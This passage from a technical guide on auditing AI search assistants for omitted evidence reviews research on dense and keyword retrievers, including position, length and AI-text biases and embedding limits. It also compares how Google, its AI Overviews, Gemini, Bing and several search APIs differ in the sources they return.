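Here h_q(q) is the query's vector, h_d(d) is the document's, and the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. If the query's vector is (0.6, 0.8), a document at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a document at (1, 0) scores 0.6. In practice, vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, called dimensions. Most models scale every vector to length 1, so their scores run from −1 to 1.

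The documents with the highest scores are the query's *nearest neighbours*. In a corpus the size of BrowseComp-Plus, which has about 100,000 documents, checking every document takes about 410 million multiplications with 4,096-dimensional embeddings. An ordinary computer can do this quickly. Larger systems often use approximate search, which skips most of the corpus, but an auditor with a small corpus has no reason to accept the risk that it will occasionally miss a document that belongs in the top ten.

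A dense retriever scores every document, so it returns ten results even when the corpus contains nothing relevant. BM25 at least returns nothing when no document contains any of the query's words. The relevance check therefore matters even more when the reference retriever is dense.

An embedding model encodes each document before anyone asks a question, so one vector has to serve every question the document might answer. A *reranker* avoids this by processing the query and document together. It is too slow to run on a whole corpus, so search systems usually apply it only to the top results of a faster retriever.

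Long documents cause a further problem because every embedding model has a maximum input length. BERT-base, an older model, accepts 512 tokens, and some newer models accept 32,000. Whoever builds the index may set a lower limit to save time. If the no-benefit finding comes after the cutoff, it doesn't affect the document's vector, so no query can match it. Splitting documents into passages avoids the cutoff, but the passage with the finding may say only that "the intervention had no effect on pain", without mentioning desks. Adding the document's title to each passage would probably help. The auditor also has to merge passages from the same document, or one long review could fill half of the top ten results.

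### Short texts, early answers and repeated names

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested what raises a document's score apart from containing the answer. They used Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia articles in which annotators have marked facts such as where a person was educated. For each fact, they had a question, its answer and a sentence containing both the answer and the name in the question. They then built two versions of a document that differed in one respect and compared the scores. Each test used 250 questions.

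- **Length:** The sentence with the answer scored higher alone than when the rest of the article followed it.
- **Position:** The same sentences scored higher with the answer at the top than with it further down.
- **Repetition:** Two extra sentences that repeated the name raised the score more than two neutral sentences did, although neither pair added anything to the answer.
- **Exact wording:** A question with the short form of a name scored higher against a document with the same short form than against one with the long form.

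The researchers report these differences as t-statistics, the average difference divided by its standard error. With 250 pairs, a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The exact-wording test gave 16.6 for Dragon+, one of the better models in the study. A high t-statistic shows that the difference is consistent, but not that it is large enough to move a document from 5th place to 15th.

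Retrievers did much worse on the combined test, which compared two documents. One repeated the name twice and then added a sentence that mentioned it without giving the answer. The other placed the answer between two copies of the same four unrelated sentences. Six fairly small, older retrievers (Contriever, a further-trained version of Contriever, RetroMAE, COCO-DR, Dragon+ and Dragon-RoBERTa) scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of cases. Two retrievers added later did little better: 7.6% for ColBERTv2, which keeps a separate vector for each token, and 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B, a larger model built for questions that require reasoning.

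These percentages aren't error rates for ordinary searches, because the researchers designed the pair to combine several weaknesses, and few real pages surround one useful sentence with eight about something else. BM25 would probably fail on many of the same pairs, since it also rewards repeated query words and short documents. The test does show which way a dense ranking is likely to err. A short blog post that keeps repeating "standing desk" and "back pain" has an advantage over a trial report with one relevant paragraph in the middle.

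Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that unrelated text "pollutes" the document's vector. This could happen in a model that averages over the text. Suppose the query and the relevant sentence both have the vector (1, 0), and three unrelated sentences each have the vector (0, 1). Alone, the relevant sentence scores 1 against the query. The average of all four sentences is (0.25, 0.75), which scores about 0.32 after scaling to length 1. Real models mix information between sentences before averaging, and some use a single token's vector instead of an average, but they still have to fit the whole document into one vector.

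These experiments varied whether a document contained the answer, but not whether it supported or contradicted a claim. So they don't show whether a dense retriever ranks adverse evidence lower than supporting evidence of the same length and layout, which is an important comparison for an omission audit.

### Position effects in newer models

Newer models have the same problem with position, though to very different degrees. In *PosIR*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten embedding models, including the Qwen3-Embedding family, on questions in ten languages and 31 subject areas. They recorded where in the document each answer was, and grouped documents by length so that the general difficulty of long documents wouldn't look like an effect of position.

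Within each group, the researchers divided each document into 20 equal parts and calculated a ranking score for the questions whose answers fell in each part. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest scores as a percentage of the highest.

| Model | Documents up to 512 tokens | Documents of about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| inf-retriever-v1 | 14% | 18% |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 14% | 22% |
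| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 12% | 34% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 21% | 49% |
| gte-multilingual-base | 21% | 62% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 19% | 81% |
| Average of all ten models | 18% | 41% |

Most models did worse as the answer moved towards the end of the document, but NV-Embed-v2 favored late text. Its training used mostly short English inputs, which may explain its poor overall results on long documents. Neither a model's size nor the way it forms its vector reliably predicted how much the answer's position affected its results, so an auditor can't avoid the problem by choosing a bigger model.

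Document length also lowered scores, separately from position. Qwen3-Embedding-8B's average ranking score fell from 72.7 on the shortest documents to 53.9 on the longest. The longest documents in *PosIR* are only a few pages, much shorter than a typical journal article. The benchmark covers only position and length, so it doesn't show whether newer models still favor repeated names and exact wording as strongly as the ones Fayyaz and colleagues tested.

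Training data is part of the cause. Developers typically train a dense retriever on pairs of questions and relevant passages, raising the score of each correct pair and lowering the scores of others. A common source is MS MARCO, a large set of real Bing queries in which the relevant text tends to come early. Yu, Han and Park (2026) tested this explanation in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* by training eight models on questions whose answers came only from the beginning, only from the middle, only from the end, or evenly from all three.

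Every model did best when the answer was in the position it had been trained on. On one set of longer texts, ModernBERT-large trained on early answers scored 0.778 when the answer was at the beginning and 0.447 when it was at the end. After training on late answers, the same model scored 0.475 at the beginning and 0.743 at the end. Training on an even mix of positions reduced the gap between positions by 56% to 87% compared with the worst of the unevenly trained versions. Another possible remedy is to adjust the model's attention, the weights that control how much each token contributes to the vector. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) examines whether this improves retrieval.

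An auditor who picks a model from a leaderboard may choose one with a strong position effect. On three standard test sets, Yu and colleagues' models trained on early answers had the best average score, 0.393, compared with 0.345 for the evenly trained versions, because two of the sets have most of their answers near the beginning. The evenly trained versions did better on the third set, SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out. SciFact consists of scientific claims, so it is the closest of the three to an audit of medical evidence.

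BM25 ignores word order, so moving a sentence within a document doesn't change the document's score. The figures for texts under 512 tokens suggest that splitting documents into short passages would considerably reduce the effect of a sentence's position on a dense retriever's scores, but not remove it.

### How many different result lists a vector can produce

Better training can't remove every limit, because a vector of fixed length can only distinguish so many sets of documents. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) calculate that number in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*.

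Take a corpus of n documents and suppose that, for every possible set of k documents, some query should return exactly that set as its top k. With 46 documents and k = 2, that means 1,035 different pairs. Suppose also that the lowest-scoring document in the set must beat the highest-scoring document outside it by at least 2γ. This margin keeps small errors, such as rounding, from changing the result. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

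d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

The proof compares two different sets, S and T. At least one document, i, is in S but not T, and another, j, is in T but not S. With the query for S, i must score at least 2γ higher than j, and with the query for T, j must score at least 2γ higher than i. Since all the vectors have length 1, both conditions can hold only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. The large ball's volume is (1 + 1/γ)^d times that of a small one, so there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)^d sets. Taking logarithms gives the formula.

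This minimum is easy to meet for a top ten. With γ = 0.1, it is 52 dimensions for a corpus of a million documents and only 100 for 100 billion, while large embedding models have up to 4,096. It becomes a problem for very deep result lists, reaching 3,296 for k = 1,000 and a million documents. The minimum also depends on the margin. Without a margin, and with unlimited numerical precision, about 2k dimensions are enough for a corpus of any size.

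Real systems need more dimensions than the minimum. Weller and colleagues optimized the vectors directly, without using any text, until every pair of documents had a query that returned it. With 45 dimensions, this worked for up to about 626 documents. Fitting a curve to such results, they estimate a maximum of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, which stop at 45 dimensions. An auditor also doesn't need a retriever that can return every possible pair, only one that can return the sets of documents that answer real questions.

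The same researchers then tested trained models with a deliberately simple dataset, LIMIT. It contains 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?" Exactly two documents answer each question. The table shows each retriever's recall at 100.

| Retriever | Recall at 100 |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 93.6% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 54.8% |
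| Promptriever | 18.9% |
| GritLM | 12.9% |
| Gemini Embeddings | 10.0% |
| E5-Mistral | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 Embeddings | 4.8% |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 3.3% |

All the models below GTE-ModernColBERT use one vector per document. Shortening their vectors generally made the results worse, so the number of dimensions matters, but it can't be the main reason for these scores. In a smaller version of the dataset, with only the 46 documents that answer at least one question, 12 dimensions are enough in principle. Promptriever, with 4,096, placed only 54% of the correct documents in its top two. Training another model on similar questions raised its recall at 10 to only 2.8% on the full dataset. The models apparently have trouble keeping dozens of unrelated facts separate within one vector.

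That is a realistic worry for a systematic review that covers a dozen treatments for back pain, including standing desks. LIMIT also gives BM25 an unusual advantage, because the questions and documents use the same words and the researchers checked BM25's worst failures while cleaning the list of likes. When they replaced words in the 46 documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for Qwen3 Embeddings, and most of the single-vector models overtook it.

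### AI-written pages in the reference set

Some dense retrievers also rank AI-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. If a reference retriever does this, a machine-written summary of the standing-desk trial could push the trial itself out of the top ten. The auditor might then report the summary as an omission and never see the original.

Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair each human-written passage with an AI-written version designed to keep its meaning. They measured the share of the top five results that came from each source, giving higher ranks more weight, and subtracted the AI share from the human share. A score of −0.1 therefore means that AI-written passages made up 55% of the top five results by weight.

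The five retrievers trained mainly on labelled examples of relevant passages favored AI-written text on every dataset, with scores from −0.010 to −0.340, although some of the smaller differences could be chance. The five general-purpose embedding models had mixed results, and one of them, BCE, mostly favored human text. The three models trained without relevance labels also had mixed results. Contriever, for example, scored +0.280 on one dataset and −0.273 on another. None of the 13 is a recent large model such as Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so an auditor who uses such a model would have to test it separately.

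Researchers disagree about why dense retrievers score AI-written text higher. Earlier work attributed this to the similar design of retrievers and text-generating models, or to retrievers favouring text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. Huang and colleagues argue that relevance training can cause it. In MS MARCO, the passages labelled relevant are more predictable than the rest and use slightly rarer words, and AI-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. A model that learns to recognise relevant passages partly by their style will therefore also score AI-written text higher.

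The paper's best evidence comes from taking the three models without relevance training and training them on MS MARCO. SimCSE went from +0.384 to −0.053 on the MS MARCO test, and Contriever went from +0.280 to +0.012. Across all models and datasets, the score moved towards AI-written text in 34 of 42 cases. In most of the other cases, the model already favored AI-written text before the training and favored it less afterwards. So relevance training seems to push models towards a mild preference for AI-written text, whatever their starting point.

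The evidence on style is weaker. Across about 58 million query-document pairs, the correlation between a passage's perplexity and its score was between −0.033 and −0.021, which would account for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Perplexity and word rarity may be poor measures of whatever the models pick up. In the embedding vectors, the average difference between relevant and non-relevant passages points in a similar direction to the difference between AI-written and human-written ones, and removing that component reduced the preference for AI-written text. This doesn't rule out the older explanation based on perplexity, since relevance training could teach a model to favor predictable text.

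Length doesn't explain the preference either. The AI-written passages were often shorter, which could have helped them, but the relevance-trained models still ranked them higher after the researchers made them longer than the human versions. An auditor can reduce the effect of this bias by checking whether a page reports original evidence or only repeats another source, and by adding the original to the reference set when a summary leads to it.

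### Documents that hardly ever appear

The experiments so far start with a suspected weakness and test for it. *Retrievability* instead measures how often each document turns up across many queries, without asking why. In the notation of Sinha, Mall and Roy (2024), in *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies*, a document's retrievability is

r(d) = sum over all queries of o_q × f(k_dq, c)

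Here k_dq is the document's rank for query q, and f is 1 if that rank is c or better and 0 otherwise. The weight o_q reflects how likely the query is, and researchers usually give every query the same weight. With equal weights of 1, r(d) is the number of queries for which the document ranks in the top c.

The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure income inequality, then summarises how unevenly a retriever spreads those appearances. With N documents sorted from the lowest r to the highest,

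G = sum of (2i − N − 1) × r(d_i), divided by N × the sum of all r(d_i)

where i is the document's place in the sorted list. If four documents appear 0, 1, 2 and 5 times, the top line is 0 − 1 + 2 + 15 = 16, the bottom line is 4 × 8 = 32, and G is 0.5. If each appears twice, G is 0. A value near 1 means that a few documents take almost all the places.

In *T-Retrievability*, Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025) compared lexical and neural rankers on 8.8 million passages and about 101,000 real Bing queries. They used a variant of the retrievability score that gives passages more credit for higher ranks within the top hundred. By this measure, BM25 concentrated its results on fewer passages than two neural systems did. Its Gini coefficient was 0.473, compared with 0.399 for the dense retriever TCT-ColBERT and 0.395 for SPLADE, which uses a neural network to choose and weight the words in a lexical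 index.

But some passages should appear more often because they answer more questions. To allow for this, Chang and colleagues sorted the queries into 5,000 groups by topic and calculated a coefficient for each group. No retriever was clearly the most even. BM25 was slightly more even on average, at 0.288 compared with 0.297 for TCT-ColBERT and 0.306 for SPLADE, but its most uneven group reached 0.741, compared with 0.542 for TCT-ColBERT's.

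The choice of queries can matter more than the choice of ranker. Sinha and colleagues used BM25 to run different sets of queries on the same 528,000 news articles. The Gini coefficient was 0.31 with one set of artificial queries and 0.60 with real queries from an old AOL search log. Individual documents' scores barely correlated between most query sets, so a document that is easy to find with one set may be hard to find with another.

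A retriever that returned random documents would have a very low coefficient, so a low coefficient isn't a goal in itself. The counts for individual documents are more useful to an auditor. For example, an auditor who knows of 20 good trials on back pain from a published review could run a few hundred realistic questions about back pain through the reference retriever and count how often each trial reaches the top ten. If a trial never does, the audit can't report it as missing, however many assistants leave it out.

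### SAGE and BrowseComp-Plus: opposite results

When keyword and embedding retrievers search the same corpus, which kind does better depends heavily on the test. On BrowseComp-Plus, BM25 with default settings did far worse than Qwen3-Embedding-8B. *SAGE* reports the reverse. It contains 1,200 questions about scientific papers and a corpus of about 200,000 papers in computer science, natural science, healthcare and the humanities. The researchers gave DR Tulu, an open-source research agent, one retriever at a time as its only search tool.

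Half the questions are short-form, with a single paper as the answer, and the agent gets credit if that paper appears anywhere in its answer or citations. The others are open-ended requests for background reading, with about 10 to 18 relevant papers each. Their score is a weighted recall in which the two most relevant papers count double.

| Retriever | Short-form, 5 results per search | Short-form, 10 results | Open-ended, 5 results | Open-ended, 10 results |
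|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 75.8% | 81.2% | 25.5% | 30.7% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 46.9% | 63.0% | 26.0% | 33.0% |
| ReasonIR | 38.7% | 49.3% | 17.3% | 26.2% |

BM25 did much better than gte-Qwen2 on the short-form questions, but gte-Qwen2 was slightly ahead on the open-ended ones. The short-form questions probably suit BM25 unusually well, because many of them identify the target paper by the titles of papers it cites, and those titles also appear in the target's text. When the researchers removed this kind of clue, accuracy with BM25 fell by about 25%, more than when they removed any other kind.

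*SAGE* offers three explanations for the difference from BrowseComp-Plus. The first is that SAGE's documents are about twice as long, averaging 13,376 tokens compared with 6,733, and the evidence in them is more spread out. BrowseComp-Plus documents often have the answer on the first page, where dense retrievers do best.

Second, in the BrowseComp-Plus index, Qwen3-Embedding-8B encoded only the first 4,096 tokens of each document, while BM25 indexed the full text. Because the answers were so near the beginning, this truncation may have helped by removing irrelevant text, though it would normally be a handicap. *SAGE* encoded up to 32,000 tokens, so each vector had to cover far more text. Adding eight keywords and some publication details to the top of each paper raised BM25's short-form score at five results by 8 points, but raised the two dense models' scores by less than 2 points each.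 A few added words apparently barely change the vector of such a long document.

The third explanation is that DR Tulu writes strings of keywords, which suit BM25, whereas developers train dense retrievers on ordinary sentences. The paper's follow-up experiment weakens this argument. SearchR1-32B, an agent that writes its queries in natural language, scored 35.0% on the short-form questions with BM25, 17.5% with gte-Qwen2 and 12.9% with ReasonIR. BM25's relative lead was even larger than with DR Tulu, although SearchR1-32B scored low with every retriever, partly because it searched only about once per question.

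*SAGE* also suggests that dense retrievers return less varied results, which may partly explain why ReasonIR scored below BM25 but can't explain why gte-Qwen2 did. With five results per search, BM25 contributed 2.97 different papers per search and ReasonIR only 1.98. The paper's figures give about 2.95 for gte-Qwen2, which still scored 29 points below BM25.

These explanations all leave out BM25's settings, although in tests by Meng and colleagues, stronger length normalisation alone put BM25 ahead of Qwen3-Embedding-8B on BrowseComp-Plus. The dense models also differed between the two benchmarks. Much of the apparent contradiction quite possibly comes from how each group set up its retrievers.

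The open-ended questions are the better guide for an omission audit, because the auditor wants to find as many relevant sources as possible, not one hidden paper. On these questions, with ten results per search, gte-Qwen2 led in computer science by 28.9% to 20.3%, but BM25 led in healthcare by 36.2% to 33.5%. A gap of less than three points on 150 healthcare questions is a weak reason to choose BM25 for the standing-desk audit. A better test would be to run both retrievers on a few back-pain questions with known trials, using the same passages and number of results, and count how many trials each one finds.

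## Commercial web search: how engines rank and how far they disagree

BM25 and dense retrievers can search only a corpus that someone has already collected. An auditor checking answers about the open web rarely has one and will usually send the question to a commercial engine such as Google or Bing. The engine searches a far larger corpus, but the auditor can no longer explain the ranking word by word, as they could with BM25.

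Much of what outsiders know about how Google ranks pages comes from its help pages for website owners and from the US government's antitrust case against the company, in which Google employees and outside experts testified. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) set out much of this evidence in its remedies opinion.

### What an engine adds to text matching

An engine narrows down the web before anyone types a query. Its crawler, a program that downloads pages, finds new ones mainly by following links from pages it already knows. Google doesn't guarantee that it will crawl, index or show any page, according to its *In-Depth Guide to How Google Search Works*. Owners can block the crawler, some pages need a login, and Google may leave out pages with poor content. According to an exhibit in the court case, Google extracts about a trillion links, then removes duplicates to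 leave about 100 billion for possible indexing. Quality and popularity signals also influence how often the crawler returns to a page, so a correction to a little-read trial report may take a while to reach the index.

Coverage differs between engines, and the gaps are probably worst for obscure sources. Witnesses in the case described an "80–20 problem": a company with enough money can build an index that answers 80% of queries in the short to medium term, but the other 20% need very specific and often obscure pages. A small trial of standing desks could easily be on one of those pages, so if a smaller engine doesn't return it, that is only weak evidence that it isn't on the web.

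Google ranks indexed pages by combining many signals. Some describe the text, as BM25 does, and others describe how people and other websites treat the page. PageRank, one of Google's earliest signals, raises a page's score when many pages link to it, especially if those pages are themselves important. Navboost uses the number of clicks a page received for a particular query. Two exhibits suggest that a separate popularity signal draws on visits from Google's Chrome browser and the number of links to a page, although the court heard no testimony about how it works. Google also uses deep-learning models, which may share some of the dense retrievers' preferences, such as favoring an answer near the top of a page. An auditor can't easily test this, because Google doesn't let outsiders edit a document in its index and compare the scores.

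Links, clicks and visits measure attention, which is a poor guide to the strength of evidence. A furniture shop's website with thousands of links pointing to it can outrank a trial that a few hundred people have read, even if both match the query equally well.

*A Guide to Google Search Ranking Systems* describes further rules that could change an audit's verdict. Google generally shows no more than two pages from one site among the top results, and usually counts subdomains as part of the main site. PubMed and PubMed Central, the US government's free databases of medical papers, both have addresses under nih.gov. If six good trials of standing desks appear only in those two databases, the auditor may see just two of them in the top ten.

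Google also favors recent pages for queries where people expect new material. That makes sense for an earthquake, but it could push down a ten-year-old trial if Google treated the question about standing desks the same way. Google can also lower the rank of everything on a site that attracts many valid copyright removal requests, and it treats defamation complaints similarly. A site that collects complaints about a product could conceivably lose rank this way, which would make any adverse evidence it holds harder to find.

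Website owners respond by designing pages to rank well, which is called search engine optimisation. Google filters spam and limits the credit a site gets for an address like best-standing-desks-for-back-pain.com, but many of these pages get through. The four shop pages and furniture blogs in the standing-desk example don't count as omissions, but they take up four of the top ten places, so an auditor who set k = 10 has in effect looked at only six documents.

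The same query can also return different pages to different people, depending on their location, language and device. Google gives the example of a search for bicycle repair shops, which returns different results in Paris and Hong Kong. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025) describes an experiment in which automated browsers ran general queries and queries about the Israel-Palestine conflict on Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. When the browsers differed in language as well as location, the engines prioritized local results that matched the language.

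Changing the language of a question can change which domains appear as much as changing the engine does. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* reports a Jaccard similarity of 0.034 between the domains Google's AI search showed for Chinese and English versions of the same questions. The similarity between Baidu's and Google's domains for the Chinese questions was 0.032. An auditor should therefore search in the user's language first and consider evidence in other languages separately.

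### Three products called "web search"

In an audit, a reference retriever called "web search" could be an engine's own results page, a copy of that page from another company, or a search service for AI agents.

The results page a person sees in a browser mixes the ranked results with advertisements, maps and AI summaries, which the auditor has to remove. Google says it takes no payment for ranking, so the advertisements are separate from the list the auditor wants. Collecting thousands of these pages is difficult. Soni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, found that tests meant to keep out automated visitors often blocked an AI agent when it opened Google or Bing in a browser.

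Companies such as SerpAPI and Serper sell copies of Google's results. Customers send a query and get back the titles, addresses and snippets (the few lines of text under each result) in a form that software can read. The research agent in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), for example, searches Google through Serper. With SerpAPI, the auditor can also choose the city and type of device the search appears to come from. The copy should be close to Google's own ranking, though the search is made without signing in to Google. The auditor may also lose access to these copies later.

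Brave, Tavily, Exa and Firecrawl sell search APIs that many AI agents use. These services differ in the text they return as well as in their rankings. Soni and colleagues report that Brave took its snippets from the page, while Exa and Tavily returned language-model summaries that sometimes contained errors. An auditor who labels stance from such a summary could therefore record a trial as supporting the assistant's answer when the trial contradicts it.

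Date filters also vary, which matters if the audit should include only documents that existed when the assistant answered. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that Brave's filter was quite reliable, though each page's content still needed a second check. Brief tests of Perplexity, AskNews, Exa, Serper and Tavily found at least one problem with each: a poor or missing date filter, snippets without the full page, or a high price.

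Assistants may use a search system that auditors cannot buy access to. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google supplies its Gemini models with web results through an internal system called FastSearch, which retrieves fewer documents than Google Search and is therefore faster, but produces lower-quality results. Google's cloud customers can get information from those results, but not the ranked list. Microsoft's Copilot uses Bing for some queries. OpenAI asked Google for a partnership, Google declined, and OpenAI began building its own index. An auditor who compares Gemini with Google's results page is therefore using results from a better search than Gemini had. This comparison is reasonable for assessing what a user would have found by searching Google, but it doesn't show that the model ignored results it received.

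### Google compared with its own AI products

Grossman and colleagues measured how far Google's ordinary results differ from the sources its AI products use. They collected 11,500 queries, including 5,000 representative ones from real users. The rest were product searches, debate questions, requests for explanations from Reddit, local searches, and factual questions worded as both full sentences and keywords. On December 7 and 8, 2025, they sent every query to Google through SerpAPI, as if from a phone in Newark, New Jersey, and saved the first page of ordinary results and any AI Overview. They also sent the queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google Search switched on.

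An AI Overview appeared for 65.6% of the queries. All three systems returned sources for 7,439 queries. The table shows the average RBO between their source lists, matched by exact URL, for all 7,439 queries and for five of the nine query types.

| Queries | AI Overviews and Google | Gemini and Google | AI Overviews and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 7,439 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Real user queries | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
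| Requests for explanations | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Debate questions | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Local searches | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Product keywords | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The overall Jaccard similarities were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.11. Unlike in some earlier comparisons, list length doesn't explain the low scores, because all three systems returned about nine sources on average. On debate questions, where adverse evidence matters most, AI Overviews had their highest overlap with Google, while Gemini's overlap was well below its average. AI Overviews also opened with a yes or a no on a third of these questions, compared with 6% for Gemini.

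Google's ordinary results drew more on popular sites than AI Overviews or Gemini did. The 1,000 most popular domains supplied 37.8% of sources in ordinary results, 36.5% in AI Overviews and 27.9% in Gemini. For the top-ranked source, the figures were 52.7%, 40.0% and 32.6%. Grossman and colleagues also compared sources for the same query and found that both AI products were less likely than ordinary search to return government and university sites, and more likely to return Google's own sites, such as YouTube.

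A Google reference set will therefore tend to include public-health agencies and university hospitals the assistant didn't cite, and some of those may be real omissions. It will also tend to leave out specialist sites the assistant did cite. Popularity is only loosely related to reliability. For questions about politicians, a rating service that covered about half the sources classed 10.6% of those from ordinary Google search as having medium or low credibility, compared with 11.4% for AI Overviews and 15.0% for Gemini. AI Overviews were barely worse than ordinary search on this measure.

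Gemini omitted some sources because their publishers had blocked it, not because of how it ranked or chose sources. Grossman and colleagues list 21 large publishers that Google and AI Overviews each returned for at least 20 queries and that Gemini never cited. All 21 had blocked Google-Extended in their robots.txt files, a setting that keeps a site's pages out of Gemini's training and cited sources. They include Nature, Wiley and ScienceDirect, which host many medical trials. If the no-benefit trial were on ScienceDirect, Google could return it, but Gemini apparently couldn't cite that page. An auditor can check a site's public robots.txt file for this block before counting the omission against the assistant.

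### Small changes to a search, and a change of engine

Grossman and colleagues then tested how much each system's sources changed when they repeated a search or changed a minor detail. They ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, and also compared searches from Newark with searches from Austin, Texas, and phone searches with desktop searches. For 200 queries, they made cosmetic edits, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark. The table gives the average RBO between the two lists in each comparison.

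| What changed | Google's ordinary results | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| City | 0.84 | 0.68 | – |
| Device | 0.79 | 0.53 | – |
| City and device | 0.77 | 0.53 | – |
| Cosmetic edit to the query | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Truncated RBO can't produce scores this high for lists this short, so these figures aren't comparable with truncated ones.

Google's ordinary results were the most stable of the three, but two auditors who sent the same query at the same moment would still get slightly different reference sets. Tidying up the user's punctuation would add a little more variation. The average RBO between AI Overviews and Google was 0.23 with simulated phone searches and 0.31 when the researchers repeated the comparison with desktop searches on smaller samples. An audit that simulates a phone would therefore make AI Overviews look further from Google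 than one that simulates a desktop computer.

The researchers also checked whether SerpAPI's results resembled what a person sees. They ran the same 100 queries in a signed-in Chrome browser while collecting results through SerpAPI from two cities. For ordinary results, the browser and SerpAPI lists had an average RBO of 0.79, about the same as the 0.81 between the two SerpAPI lists. Two signed-in runs agreed slightly more, at 0.89. These scores are good evidence that SerpAPI can stand in for Google, but weak evidence about personalisation, because the signed-in searches all came from one researcher's account.

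Switching engines had a much larger effect than any of these changes. When Grossman and colleagues compared Google's ordinary results with Bing's on the same 100 queries, the average RBO was 0.14, lower than the 0.23 between Google and AI Overviews and the 0.21 between Google and Gemini.

If an auditor used Bing as the reference and treated Google's ordinary results as an assistant's citations, Google Search would score 0.14, lower than either of Google's AI products scored with Google as the reference. Bing and Google have different indexes and rank pages differently, and that alone is enough to produce a very low score, so the result would not show that Google Search leaves out more evidence than AI Overviews do. An assistant that scores 0.2 against Google may likewise have used a different but good search. Replacing one respectable reference with another can change an audit's result by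 more than the difference the auditor wants to measure.

The Bing comparison used only 100 queries, against 7,439 for the others, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. Still, for scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.14, the standard error with 100 queries is at most about 0.035, and probably much less. The gaps of 0.09 and 0.07 are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the true figure for Bing could easily be 0.12 or 0.17. The mix of queries also differed, because the 100 came from the whole benchmark, while the 7,439 included only queries with an AI Overview, and those were rare for product keywords. This difference seems to matter little, since weighting the published score for each query type by its share of the full benchmark gives about 0.22 for both AI products.

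*Googling the Big Lie* (2024) reports a similar gap, measured by domain instead of exact URL. It compared results for identical searches about the false claim that the 2020 US election was stolen. Google's domains overlapped with Bing's by 13% in the UK and by 10% in both Ohio and California, and with DuckDuckGo's by 14% to 20%.

The engines also returned different mixes of views. Almost half of Google's relevant results focused mainly on thoroughly debunking the claim, compared with 32% of DuckDuckGo's and 25% of Bing's. If an assistant had repeated the claim, an auditor would have found almost twice the share of adverse evidence using Google as using Bing. This is one highly political topic, so the size of the gap may not carry over to back pain. Still, an auditor can't assume that two engines that return different sources will agree on the balance of evidence.

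Another assistant's citations would make an even less dependable reference. Tannenbaum compared the pages that AI search engines cited for the same prompts on June 6, 2026. In 85% of 73 comparisons, the two engines cited no page in common, and the average Jaccard similarity was 0.008. Ten prompts had answers from all four engines in the study, and for those prompts no two engines shared a page among their first five citations. The sample is very small, but with so little agreement, almost every source the reference assistant cites would count as an omission by the audited one.

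### Three search APIs with the same agent

A low overlap score could mean that two engines found different but equally useful pages. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, therefore checked whether the results contained evidence for the correct answer. They gave a GPT-5.4 agent 100 questions from SealQA-Hard, a benchmark of questions that tend to return conflicting or unhelpful web search results. The agent could search and open pages for up to ten rounds. They ran it with Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl in turn and kept everything else the same, including the tool that downloaded full pages.

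A second model, Kimi-K2.6, labelled each result for whether it supported or contradicted the correct answer. One researcher checked 180 labels without knowing which API the results came from, and agreed with the model on 164 of the 174 clear cases. The first five rows of the table give the number of questions out of 100.

| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent answered correctly | 25 | 25 | 26 |
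| First search showed support for the correct answer | 24 | 12 | 9 |
| Top result of the first search showed support | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| At least one snippet contradicted the correct answer | 27 | 21 | 28 |
| Benchmark's listed source appeared in some search | 59 | 57 | 60 |
| Median amount of search text per question, in tokens | 7,810 | 5,911 | 2,704 |

The three APIs have similar results in the first row, but with 100 questions, the margin of error allows a true difference of about nine correct answers in either direction. The second row shows a clear difference, with Brave's first search showing support on twice as many questions as Tavily's. The agent's choice of words doesn't explain this, because on 74 questions it sent exactly the same first query to all three APIs, and the first search showed support on 20, 10 and 7 of those questions.

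Selvam and Ghosh ran the three APIs one after another over about two hours instead of alternating between them, so some of the difference could come from changes on the web or in the services during that time. Such changes seem unlikely to have doubled the amount of support.

The unequal amount of text is a bigger problem. Brave returned extra snippets for each page, and the agent saw almost three times as much search text from Brave as from Firecrawl. Per thousand tokens, Brave returned 0.113 supporting results, Firecrawl 0.099 and Tavily 0.057. Adjusting for length removes most of Brave's lead over Firecrawl, but its lead over Tavily remains.

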